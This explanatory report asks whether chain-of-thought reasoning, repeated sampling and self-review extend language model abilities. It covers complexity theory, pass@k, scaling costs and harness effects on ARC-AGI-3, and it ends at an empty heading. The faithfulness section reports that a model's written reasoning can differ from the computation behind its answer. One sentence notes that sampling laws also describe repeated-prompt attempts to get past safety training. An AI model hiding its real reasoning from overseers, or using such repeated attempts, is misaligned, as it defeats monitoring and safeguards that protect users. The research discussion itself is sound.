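# Whether extended reasoning and self-review extend what language models can do

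## What are extended reasoning and self-review, and what would count as extending ability?

Extended reasoning and self-review are two ways of getting better answers from a language model without building a larger one. A language model is a neural network trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next; ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on such networks. In extended reasoning, the model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer, sometimes for many pages. In self-review, it receives its own draft with an instruction to find the faults and write a better version. Both methods use more computation per question than a direct answer, and researchers disagree about whether the extra computation gives the model new abilities or helps it use the ones it already had more consistently.

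### How a language model produces text

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words and punctuation marks. The network passes all the tokens so far through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes the numbers it receives from the layer below. The last layer produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. This run through the layers is called a forward pass, and it yields one token. The software appends that token to the text, runs the network again on the longer text, and repeats this until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer.

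Designers fix the number of layers when they build the network, so in the standard design a hard question gets no more layers per pass than an easy one. If the answer has to be the next token, the model must do all the work in one pass. Writing intermediate results first lets it spread the work over several passes, because each token it writes becomes part of the input to later passes. Which problems need this is a question for complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require.

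Inference-time computation is the computation a model uses while answering, rather than during training. Many papers call it test-time compute, and call using more of it test-time scaling. *Trust but Verify!* (2025), a survey of the field, includes in its definition that the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed.

### Three ways to spend more computation on a question

The simplest form of extended reasoning is a longer chain of thought, the text in which a model writes intermediate steps before its final answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight examples with step-by-step solutions before each question. One question was how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only final answers. When they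 included the steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, adding the steps more than doubled the accuracy of the largest models. Small models did not improve, because the chains they wrote were fluent but illogical.

Those early chains ran straight from the question to the answer. *Towards Reasoning Era*, a survey by Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), contrasts them with the long chains of recent models, which have many more steps, try several branches, and go back to an earlier step when a later one exposes a mistake.

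Another way is to ask the same question many times. The software picks tokens with some randomness, so each run can take a different course, and the runs can be independent. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports results from this method on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software bugs to fix. The model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts at each, at least one was correct for 56% of the bugs. An answer then has to be chosen from the attempts by a majority vote, a set of software tests, or a model acting as judge.

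The last way is a cycle of answer, critique and revision. In *Self-Refine* (2023), one model uses three different prompts to write an answer, give feedback on it, and revise it using that feedback, without any training. The loop continues until a stopping condition is met. This process is intrinsic self-correction if the loop uses no outside information, which is very different from having external feedback on the answer from a test result, a tool or a proof checker.

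Revision can also ruin a right answer. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, give a formula for the net effect. If p is the share of first drafts that are right, r the share of wrong drafts that revision repairs, and d the share of right drafts that it ruins, accuracy changes by (1 − p)r − pd. As p rises, there are fewer wrong drafts to repair and more right ones to ruin. For example, a model that starts at 80% accuracy, repairs a fifth of its wrong answers and ruins one in twenty of its right ones gains four percentage points and loses four, so its accuracy does not change.

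In practice the methods mix. A recent model may criticise and revise its own steps inside a single chain of thought, and a developer can sample many such chains and take a vote among their final answers.

### From prompting to groups of agents

In 2022, users who wanted a chain of thought had to prompt for one with examples. Self-review loops followed in 2023. Repeated sampling is older than both. OpenAI researchers sampled 200 programs per problem from a model in 2021, and in 2024 Brown and colleagues tracked the gains from drawing more samples across several tasks and models, over a ten-thousandfold range in sample count.

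Reasoning models date from 12 September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1. Developers train a reasoning model, usually by reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts), to write a long chain of thought before answering, without the user having to ask for one. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), GPT-4o, the company's standard model at the time, averaged 12% on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American school students. o1 averaged 74% with one sample per problem, 83% with a vote among 64 samples, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 samples. OpenAI has since deprecated o1, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes scaling of inference-time computation as widespread among developers.

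By September 2026, extended reasoning was being done by groups of agents, which are models that work in repeated steps with tools such as a code interpreter. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that roughly 10,000 agents, running at once and exchanging messages, resolved a famous open problem about fluid motion some 88 hours after the first agents started. The company says they used about 130 billion output tokens, compared with around fifty for the cafeteria answer of 2022.

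### Counting tries: pass@1 and pass@k

A rise in accuracy does not show what kind of improvement took place. Researchers usually investigate this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. pass@1 is the accuracy of a single try. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used pass@k in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* to evaluate Codex, an early OpenAI model for programming, on 164 short problems, each with automatic tests.

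For one problem the arithmetic is simple. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, a try fails with probability 1 − p, and all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k. So

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.02, a single try nearly always fails. The probability that a hundred tries all fail is 0.98^100, or about 0.13, so there is about an 87% chance that at least one is right. Chen, Tworek and colleagues measured the success rates in three of the rows below (0.9, 0.17 and 0.005) for Codex on actual problems; the other two are for illustration.

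| Success rate per try (p) | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.17 | 17% | 84% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.02 | 2% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 0.005 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.00001 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

Nobody knows p in advance, so Chen and colleagues estimated pass@k from data. They drew n = 200 samples per problem, counted the c correct ones, and calculated the probability that a random set of k of those samples would include at least one correct one. This probability is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Putting the measured success rate into the simpler formula instead underestimates pass@k on average.

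The formula holds for a single problem but not for the average over a benchmark. Suppose a model has an average pass@1 of 2% on a hundred problems. If every problem has p = 0.02, a hundred tries at each will solve about 87 of them. If instead the model always solves two problems and never solves the other 98, a hundred tries will solve the same two. Real benchmarks fall between these cases. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found that the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially with the number of tries, while the average over all problems improves much more slowly because a few problems have tiny success rates.

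Pass@k figures have two limitations. First, they assume that someone can recognise the right answer among the k samples. A further-trained version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with a single sample. With 100 samples per problem, at least one passed the tests for 77.5% of the problems, but when the researchers submitted only the sample to which the model gave the highest average probability, without running the tests, the figure was 44.5%. Second, a model can be right by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 63% chance of hitting the right one at least once in a thousand tries. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues therefore read a sample of the chains of thought that had led to correct answers on hard problems, to see whether the reasoning was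 sound.

### Three meanings of "extend"

A method can improve reliability by making the model consistently give an answer it could already produce. A problem with p = 0.02 is within the model's abilities in a loose sense, but a person who asks once has only a 2% chance of getting a correct answer. If a method raises p to 0.9, pass@1 rises by 88 points, while pass@100 rises only from 87% to nearly 100%. Majority voting can improve only reliability, because the winning answer must already be among the samples.

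A gain in reach is a stronger claim, because it means the model can now solve a problem that it failed at any practical number of samples. The word "practical" is needed because, as Yue and colleagues concede, even tokens drawn at random would produce a correct solution if k, the number of samples, were astronomically large. They treat values such as 128 or 1,024 as realistic, but the limit depends on budget. At a success rate of one in 100,000, a 90% chance of one correct answer takes about 230,000 samples, which is impractical for a student but conceivable for a company with a cheap automatic checker. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) observes that after the easy problems are solved, each further one often demands exponentially more computation. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, found that extra computation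 could lift a small model above one 14 times its size, but this was on problems already within reach, where the small model had some success.

Whether a method extends a model's reach also depends on the comparison. A chain of thought may well extend reach compared with the same model forced to answer at once, since thousands of one-token guesses will not produce a long derivation. A reasoning model's advantage may turn out to be mostly reliability if the comparison is with a base model, one trained only to predict text, that can write out its steps and try each problem a thousand times. Much of the disagreement in this field comes from people using different baselines.

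In the remaining sense, extending ability means making a gain permanent by storing it in the model's weights. Inference-time computation alone doesn't change the weights, so its gains are lost when the answer is finished, though text can carry a result forward for a while. In the Navier–Stokes effort, for example, OpenAI prompted its agents with a smaller group's earlier solution to a related problem, which left the weights unchanged. To make a gain permanent, developers have to train on it, either by reinforcing sampled answers that pass an automatic check or by distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of a stronger or slower one.

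A method can deliver one of these gains without the others, so this report has to assess reliability, reach and permanence separately for each later question, from self-correction to the largest reasoning runs. The distinction matters most for superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. Reliability alone would give a model that always does what it can now do only sometimes. An argument that extended reasoning leads further depends on reach. If it relies on models repeatedly improving themselves, it also depends on permanence, because each round has to start from a better model than the last.

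## Why does writing out intermediate steps help, and on which tasks?

Writing out intermediate steps helps because it spreads the work over several forward passes. The gains are largest on problems where each step depends on the previous result, as in arithmetic. They are small or absent when the answer mostly depends on recalling a fact. Researchers found the effect by experiment in 2021 and 2022 and worked out most of the theory afterwards.

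### The founding experiments

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) observed in *Show Your Work* that language models of the time could write short programs but could not predict what those programs would output. They attributed this partly to the need to run the whole program in a single forward pass. They trained models to write intermediate results into a stretch of text called a scratchpad. To add 29 and 57, a model wrote that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and then the answer, 86. For programs, it wrote out each line of code as it ran and the values of the variables after it.

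Models above a certain size learned to add numbers of up to eight digits when they were trained on examples that included the intermediate steps. They also had some success with nine- and ten-digit numbers, which they had not been trained on. Models trained only on questions and answers failed, even at a billion weights, the largest size tested.

A model seems to benefit from a scratchpad only if it writes the steps while it is answering. Scratchpads also give a model more to learn from during training, so Nye and colleagues tested whether this explained the gain. They trained models on scratchpads first and then on direct answers, and found that the scratchpad training brought no significant benefit.

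Wei and colleagues then found that large models can do this without special training, given eight worked examples in the prompt. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, removed the examples too. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, then fed the model's response back to it with a second prompt to get the final answer.

| Experiment | Task and model | Direct answer | With steps |
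|---|---|---|---|
| Nye and colleagues | Evaluating polynomials, 8 billion weights, after training | 31.8% | 50.7% |
| Nye and colleagues | Predicting the output of real programs, 137 billion weights, 374 training tasks | 10.3% | 5.1% |
| Nye and colleagues | The same, with about 17,000 extra training programs | 5.1% | 17.3% |
| Wei and colleagues | School word problems (GSM8K), PaLM, 540 billion weights | 17.9% | 56.9% |
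| Wei and colleagues | The same problems, LaMDA, 8 billion weights | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| Kojima and colleagues | The same problems, a version of GPT-3, no examples | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Kojima and colleagues | Commonsense questions, the same version of GPT-3 | 68.8% | 64.6% |

In the second and fifth rows, writing out steps made performance worse. The model had not learned to write good steps, because it had too little training data in one case and was too small in the other. In the third row, the model generated the extra training programs, and an ordinary Python interpreter produced their correct traces.

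Some of the early gains are also smaller than they look. Kojima and colleagues asked their model whether a coin was still heads up after several people had flipped it or left it alone. Direct answers scored 12.8%, well below the 50% that guessing would give, and the step-by-step prompt raised this to 91.4%. When they reworded the request for an answer, the direct score was 53.8% and the step-by-step score was 87.8%. Much of the first gap therefore probably arose because the scoring program did not accept the form of some answers.

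### Serial work and the five cups

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks in which each layer lets every token draw on the tokens before it. The hardware processes all input positions in parallel, so a long input gets a lot of computation, but little of it is serial, meaning that one operation waits for the result of another. The longest chain of dependent operations in a forward pass depends on the number of layers, which is fixed.

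Writing a token lifts this limit. The network can feed a result from its top layer back in at the bottom on the next pass, where it goes through all the layers again. The text also works as memory, since later passes can look up any earlier token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) compares writing out steps with designs that gain serial steps inside the network, without writing text.

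Tracking cups shows the difference. Five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and someone calls out pairs of positions to swap.

| Swap positions | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| 1 and 3 | C E B D A |
| 4 and 5 | C E B A D |
| 2 and 4 | C A B E D |
| 1 and 5 | D A B E C |

A model that writes down the row after each swap needs only the latest row and the next instruction to produce the new one, so every step is equally easy however long the list of swaps is.

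A model that has to answer immediately must work out the final row from the list of swaps within its layers. It can't just count how often each swap occurs, because the order matters. Swapping positions 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 turns ABC into BCA, while the reverse order gives CAB. But it can combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, halving the list each round. A thousand swaps take ten rounds and a million take twenty, which a network with dozens of layers may be able to handle. However, the number of rounds grows with the list, while the number of layers is fixed, so any given network will fail on a long enough list unless a faster method exists.

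In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran a version of this test by training small transformers from scratch to combine long series of rearrangements of five items. Some models learned from final answers alone. Others also had to predict the intermediate arrangements during training but could not read them back, which gave them the same information without the extra serial steps. A third group wrote the arrangements out and read them. Only the third group solved the task well. The other two were about 20% accurate in most settings, the same as guessing one item in five.

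This is a gain in reach, at least compared with direct answers, since a vote among a thousand random guesses is another guess.

### The theorems and the conjecture beneath them

Theorists compare transformers with circuits of simple logical gates to determine which problems need written steps. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits with a fixed depth and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length. The gates include majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Earlier work showed that a standard transformer that answers without writing intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC⁰. A larger class, NC¹, allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length, which is enough for the pairing shortcut.

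In 1986 David Barrington proved that tracking five items through rearrangements is as hard as any problem in NC¹, because fixed-depth circuits can translate every other NC¹ problem into it. A transformer without written steps could therefore track five items through any number of rearrangements only if TC⁰ and NC¹ were the same class. Most theorists believe the two classes differ, but no one has proved it.

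In the summer of 2026, there was still no proof that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰. Such a proof would show that some explicit problem needs more than TC⁰ circuits, which *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (June 2026) describes as a central open problem. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (August 2026) says only that the classes within reach of written steps are "believed to be significantly more powerful". The proof of Valiant's conjecture that Anthropic published in November 2026, covered in NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, is about circuits that add and multiply, which is a different question.

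Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the power of a transformer grows with the number of steps it may write. Their central result is

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

Here n is the length of the input, t(n) is the number of written steps, and CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with that many steps. The left side means that t(n) written steps are enough to do anything a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can do in t(n) steps. The right side means that a transformer writing t(n) steps can solve only problems that a machine with about t(n) + log n cells of memory can also solve. Adding a second limit, on running time, gives the following results.

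| Written steps on an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems that need about log n of memory, a class close to TC⁰ |
| About n | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve in one reading, but nothing that needs more than about n of memory |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

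The cups belong in the third row, because five cups have only 120 possible arrangements and a machine can give each one a state.

In the proof, the transformer simulates the Turing machine, with one token for each step. Each token records what changed in that step: the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The network finds the symbol at a given place on the tape by looking back to the most recent token that records a write there.

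This construction relies on idealised assumptions. Attention, the mechanism by which a token draws on earlier ones, must divide its weight evenly among the tokens it selects and give the rest none. A token may not attend to itself, numerical precision must grow slowly with the length of the text, and the network needs a slightly more general form of standard normalisation. The upper limits hold without most of these assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal also acknowledge that a polynomial number of passes through a large network would probably require too much computation in practice.

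Li and colleagues use a different construction, in which each written token is the output of one gate in a circuit. A transformer that writes T tokens can then compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. The numbers that mark each token's position encode the circuit, so their result allows a different network for each input length.

Part of the result does not depend on any conjecture. If the precision of each number stays fixed as inputs get longer, as it does on real hardware, a transformer that writes no intermediate steps cannot solve even all the problems in TC⁰. Mathematicians have proved that the circuits that describe such a transformer cannot compute whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s. A model can do this easily if, after each digit, it writes whether the count so far is odd or even.

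Li and colleagues explain why very short chains add almost nothing. A chain of ten tokens, each either 0 or 1, has 1,024 possible versions. A circuit can check them all in parallel and keep the consistent one, so the chain saves no depth. Checking every version stops working as chains get longer, because each extra token doubles the number of versions.

### What a model can express and what it learns

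The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their positive results do not imply that a model will learn to use its steps well. Their limits, by contrast, apply to every transformer that fits the assumptions, regardless of how it was trained. Li and colleagues trained their models on large amounts of synthetic data, with a chain designed by hand for each problem, which is possible only when the method of solution is known.

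Even on easier problems, a trained model can fall far short of what a transformer can do in theory. With three cups instead of five, the possible rearrangements have a simpler structure that circuits of fixed depth can track, so in theory a transformer needs no written steps. Yet when Kojima and colleagues asked their version of GPT-3 to track three shuffled objects, it scored 31.3% with direct answers, about the same as guessing. Writing out steps raised the score to 52.4%, which is still low for a task that people can easily do with pencil and paper.

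Li and colleagues also trained models to add numbers and keep the remainder after division by 7. This task is within TC⁰, and shallow networks could learn it without written steps on inputs of moderate length. They did much better with steps, especially on long inputs. So writing out steps can make a problem easier to learn even when the network could in principle solve it without them.

A weakness of writing out steps is that each one can go wrong. If a model updates the row of cups correctly 99% of the time and never notices a mistake, it has about a 37% chance of getting through a hundred swaps without one. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that scratchpads grow with the computation and can become hard to use reliably over long sequences. The theorems don't account for such errors because the networks in them never make mistakes.

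### Which tasks gain

The theory suggests that writing out steps should help most on serial tasks, and the broadest comparison of results supports this. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) combines a meta-analysis of published results with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Chain-of-thought prompting helped a great deal on mathematics and logic and much less on other tasks. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects, accuracy was almost the same with and without steps unless the question or response contained an equals sign.

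Much of the gain came from carrying out symbolic operations more accurately, such as doing the arithmetic once the equation is known. Models with a chain of thought still did worse at these operations than a symbolic solver, a conventional program for the same job. A calculator or short program is therefore the better tool for these operations, provided the model can state the problem correctly.

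Within arithmetic, too, writing out steps helps more when a problem takes several operations. Wei and colleagues tested LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion weights, on several sets of word problems. Its accuracy rose from 7.6% to 44.9% on problems with several operations, but only from 73.2% to 76.2% on problems with a single operation, which leave little computation to spread over several passes.

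Commonsense questions gave mixed results. Wei and colleagues found almost no gain on one well-known set, and in the table above the accuracy of Kojima and colleagues' model fell four points on it. But PaLM with a chain of thought reached 95.4% on judging whether sentences about sport were plausible, compared with 84% for an unaided sports enthusiast. Questions that look like plain recall can require a short chain of steps. In one example, a soccer player catches a pass in an American football championship, and the model has to recall the player's sport, recall the championship's sport, and compare the two.

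All these models answered directly unless asked for steps. A reasoning model writes steps without being asked, so leaving "Let's think step by step" out of the prompt no longer shows what the model can do without them. To test that, researchers now have to prevent the model from reasoning, for instance by inserting an empty block where its chain of thought would go.

### Does the content of the steps matter?

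A chain of thought could help because it gives the model more tokens to compute with, or because of what those tokens mean. Wei and colleagues tried to separate these effects. When the model wrote only dots before its answer, one for each character in the equation it needed, it was about as accurate as when it answered directly. To test whether the worked examples helped only by helping the model recall relevant knowledge, they had it write its reasoning after the answer. That also did no better than answering directly. Writing only the equation did not help much on GSM8K, but it helped on problems of one or two steps, where the equation follows easily from the words.

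The theory fits the result with the dots. A dot is the same whatever the network has computed, so it carries no result back to the first layer. Dots give the network more positions where it can compute in parallel, but they don't lengthen the longest chain of dependent operations.

Filler tokens, such as dots, can still help a model that has learned to use them. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), models were trained on a mixture of filler and genuine steps. With filler alone, they stayed at baseline accuracy on the longer problems. One model scored above 95% on shorter problems, but it still reached 93.0% with only a tenth of the filler, so it made little use of the dots.

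Newer models can answer some questions more accurately when given filler, even without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested two large Chinese models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on questions with a hidden intermediate value, such as the sum of two numerical facts that the model has to recall. On these sums, fifty dots between question and answer raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, and fifty counting tokens raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. On a task about letter positions, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 61% to 70%.

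Filler before the question had no effect, as expected, because filler tokens can draw only on the text before them. The gains from filler are real but small compared with the 39 points that PaLM gained from genuine reasoning steps on GSM8K, though the tasks and models differ. They show that a model can do useful computation while it prints meaningless text, but not that filler can replace reasoning on long serial problems, and the theory gives good reason to think it can't.

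The results in *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) are harder to reconcile with the usual account. The researchers trained transformers from scratch on problems that a formal solver can check, with the solver's own steps as the chain of thought. These models did far better than models trained on solutions alone. But models trained on corrupted chains, whose steps had nothing to do with the problem they accompanied, performed about as well as those trained on the solver's real steps, and better on problems unlike those in training.

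On those tasks, most of the gain did not come from the steps being correct. The extra tokens may have given the network more room to compute, or may have changed what it learned in training. The result may not apply to commercial models, because these networks had never learned ordinary language. A commercial model has been trained on a vast amount of human text, in which the steps of an argument usually do bear on its conclusion. A corrupted chain also could not help in the same way with the five cups, at least on long lists, where the written row is the only place the model can keep its progress.

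Li and colleagues mention a milder version of the effect in large models, where prompts still improve accuracy when their worked examples contain mistakes. This is easier to explain, because a flawed example still shows the model that it should write steps, and the model can then write better ones.

### Does the written reasoning show how the model got its answer?

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. A chain can be sound without being faithful, because a model might reach an answer in its first pass and then write a valid argument for it.

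Wei and colleagues checked soundness by reading 50 chains with which LaMDA had reached the right answer on GSM8K, and all but two were logically and mathematically correct. Their test with the reasoning placed after the answer is relevant to faithfulness, because it shows that on average the model depended on text that came before the answer. But an average over many questions cannot show whether a particular chain includes everything that influenced its answer, and Wei and colleagues leave open how to fully describe the computation behind an answer.

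A model's written steps clearly do not always match the computation that produces its answer. Valmeekam and colleagues found that even models trained entirely on correct chains could write an invalid chain and still give the correct solution, which is hard to explain if the solution came from the steps as written. The gains from filler also suggest a mismatch, since some of the computation on those questions left no readable trace.

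*Position* (2025), an essay by critics of calling intermediate steps "thoughts", argues that people assume a strong link between readable, correct steps and correct answers without showing that it exists. It also objects to using the length of a chain to measure how hard the problem was. The essay offers an argument, not experimental evidence. Its warning applies most strongly to models trained only to get the final answer right, because that training doesn't directly reward true steps.

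In theory, if a problem needs more serial work than a model's layers can do in one pass, some intermediate results have to go through the written tokens, so the text can't be entirely separate from the computation. Those results may not be in a form that a person can read. If the model could have answered in a single pass, the text need not be part of the computation. The chain of thought may be how the model found the answer, or it may be an explanation written after the answer was already settled.

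## How much does accuracy rise with more computation per question, and at what price?

Accuracy on reasoning problems usually rises by about the same number of points each time a model gets ten times as much computation per question, until it levels off. Each gain of the same size therefore costs more than the last. But prices fall quickly, and researchers disagree about whether the cost of long reasoning will remain an obstacle or is mainly a problem for early buyers.

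### Straight lines on a logarithmic axis

OpenAI announced o1 in 2024 with two charts of its accuracy on AIME, a school mathematics exam. One plotted accuracy against the computation used in reinforcement learning, and the other against the computation used while answering. The computation axes were logarithmic, and OpenAI left the numbers off them. In both charts, the points lay close to a rising straight line, so accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the computation was multiplied by a given factor.

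In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that each chart covered about a 100-fold range of computation. By his estimate, using 100 times as much computation while answering raised o1's accuracy on AIME from roughly 20% to 80%. He found a similar rise for Anthropic's first reasoning model on another version of AIME, and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Accuracy levels off sooner for some combinations of model, method and benchmark.

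A rise from 20% to 80% over a factor of 100 is 30 points for each factor of ten:

accuracy in % = 20 + 30 × log₁₀(C / C₀)

Here C is the computation per question and C₀ is the amount that gives 20% accuracy. If an answer costs $1 at 20% accuracy, it costs $10 at 50% and $100 at 80%. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the line must eventually flatten, making the full curve S-shaped with the straight part in the middle.

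Ord had warned in an earlier essay, *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025), that people misread these charts. In the familiar chart of Moore's law, the vertical axis is logarithmic, so a straight line means that the number of transistors on a chip grows exponentially. In these charts the horizontal axis is logarithmic instead, so a straight line means that the cost grows exponentially as accuracy rises.

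Costs also rise this way when a model simply attempts the same question many times. Brown and colleagues' repeated-sampling results look roughly straight between 20% and 80% on the same kind of axis. The shape of o1's curve therefore couldn't show whether long chains of reasoning were any better than many short attempts, although Ord guessed that they were.

A method that cuts the computation for every answer to a third only shifts the curve of accuracy against computation, plotted on a logarithmic scale, to the left. Making the curve steeper or raising its plateau is a bigger improvement. With twice the slope, raising accuracy from 20% to 80% would take 10 times the computation instead of 100 times. A higher plateau raises the accuracy a model can reach, which no amount of extra computation could do.

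Researchers can measure how the length of a chain of thought affects accuracy by controlling the length themselves. Comparing a model's long chains with its short ones is misleading when the model chooses the length, because it tends to write more on hard problems. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes budget forcing, used with the s1 models and their successors, s1.1, in which software either cuts the chain of thought short or makes the model continue it. In tests of an s1 model with 32 billion weights, accuracy on AIME rose as the average chain grew from roughly 500 to 8,000 tokens. The weights stayed the same, so the gain came from the extra computation rather than better training. Budget forcing raises accuracy only up to a point, and developers have combined it with majority voting to improve the same model's results further.

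### Effort settings and the harness

Users of recent reasoning models can often choose an effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers or acts. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at six settings on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and the score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people take.

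The ARC Prize Foundation ran every setting with two harnesses (software that manages a model's context, tools and repeated calls). Its paper *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and total costs.

| Effort setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
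| high | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

On the Standard harness, the score rose steadily from low to max effort, yet max effort cost the least. A likely reason is that a game takes many actions, and the model has to process its context again for each one. If thinking more before an action reduces the number of actions needed, the whole game can cost less. The rule that each tenfold increase in computation brings an equal gain describes single questions better than long tasks like these.

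The harness made a bigger difference than the effort setting. Astra scored 34 points higher on the Provider Adapter with reasoning set to none than on the Standard harness at maximum effort, and the run cost less. On the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so the model can keep using earlier work.

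OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out each game again at every move, and in long games it could no longer see its early moves. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to about a sixth. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on those games.

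OpenAI has a commercial interest in showing that its models were better than their scores, but the foundation's own runs with Astra support the same conclusion. On the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that both harnesses solved, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens than the other harness.

Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which press reports widely compared, came from different harnesses. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, the fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%. ARC Prize continues to report the Standard score because all developers get the same minimal interface, and because it thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games through that interface.

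The better harness let Astra build on work it had already done. It didn't teach the model anything, since the weights were the same in both columns. A low score on a long task may therefore reflect a lack of memory rather than reasoning ability, which matters for any claim about what a model cannot do.

The best run was still expensive compared with human labour. The foundation paid its testers roughly $12.78, before bonuses, for each game they attempted. The $18,817 spent on Astra's 99.9% run would have paid for about 1,470 human attempts at that rate.

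### What many samples buy

Coverage is the usual name for pass@k averaged over a benchmark. Brown and colleagues found that for most tasks and models it follows a curve of this form:

coverage ≈ exp(−a × k^(−b))

Here a and b are positive numbers that depend on the model and the task. When coverage is high, the share of unsolved problems follows a power law, approximately a × k^(−b). If b is 0.3, ten times as many samples cut that share in half. The curve doesn't fit some models well, including a small Llama model on a set of formal mathematics problems. Within a family of models, the curves have similar slopes but start at different places, so on a given task a weaker model needs a roughly constant multiple of the samples a stronger model needs to reach the same coverage.

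Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the power law must come from the mix of problems, because the failure rate on any single problem falls exponentially.

Suppose half the problems in a benchmark have a success rate of 0.1, a quarter have 0.01, an eighth have 0.001, and so on.

| Samples per problem | Share of problems still unsolved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 100 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 16% |
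| 10,000 | 8% |

After the first row, the unsolved share halves each time the number of samples increases tenfold. This is because with each increase, the model solves nearly all the problems in one group and almost none in the harder groups, which together contain half of the problems that were unsolved before.

How quickly coverage rises over many attempts depends on the problems with success rates near zero. If the density of problems at success rate p is proportional to p^(b − 1) near zero, then the average chance that all k attempts fail, (1 − p)^k, falls in proportion to k^(−b) when k is large. The more very hard problems there are, the smaller b is and the more slowly this average falls. If every problem had a success rate above some minimum, the average would eventually fall exponentially, as it does for a single problem. If some problems had a success rate of exactly zero, coverage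 would level off below 100%.

We therefore cannot infer from a smooth curve up to 10,000 samples whether the model will ever solve the remaining problems. The curve's shape depends on the benchmark's mix of easy and hard problems as well as on the model. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the same law also describes attempts to get past a model's safety training by trying many versions of a harmful prompt.

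### Choosing the right answer

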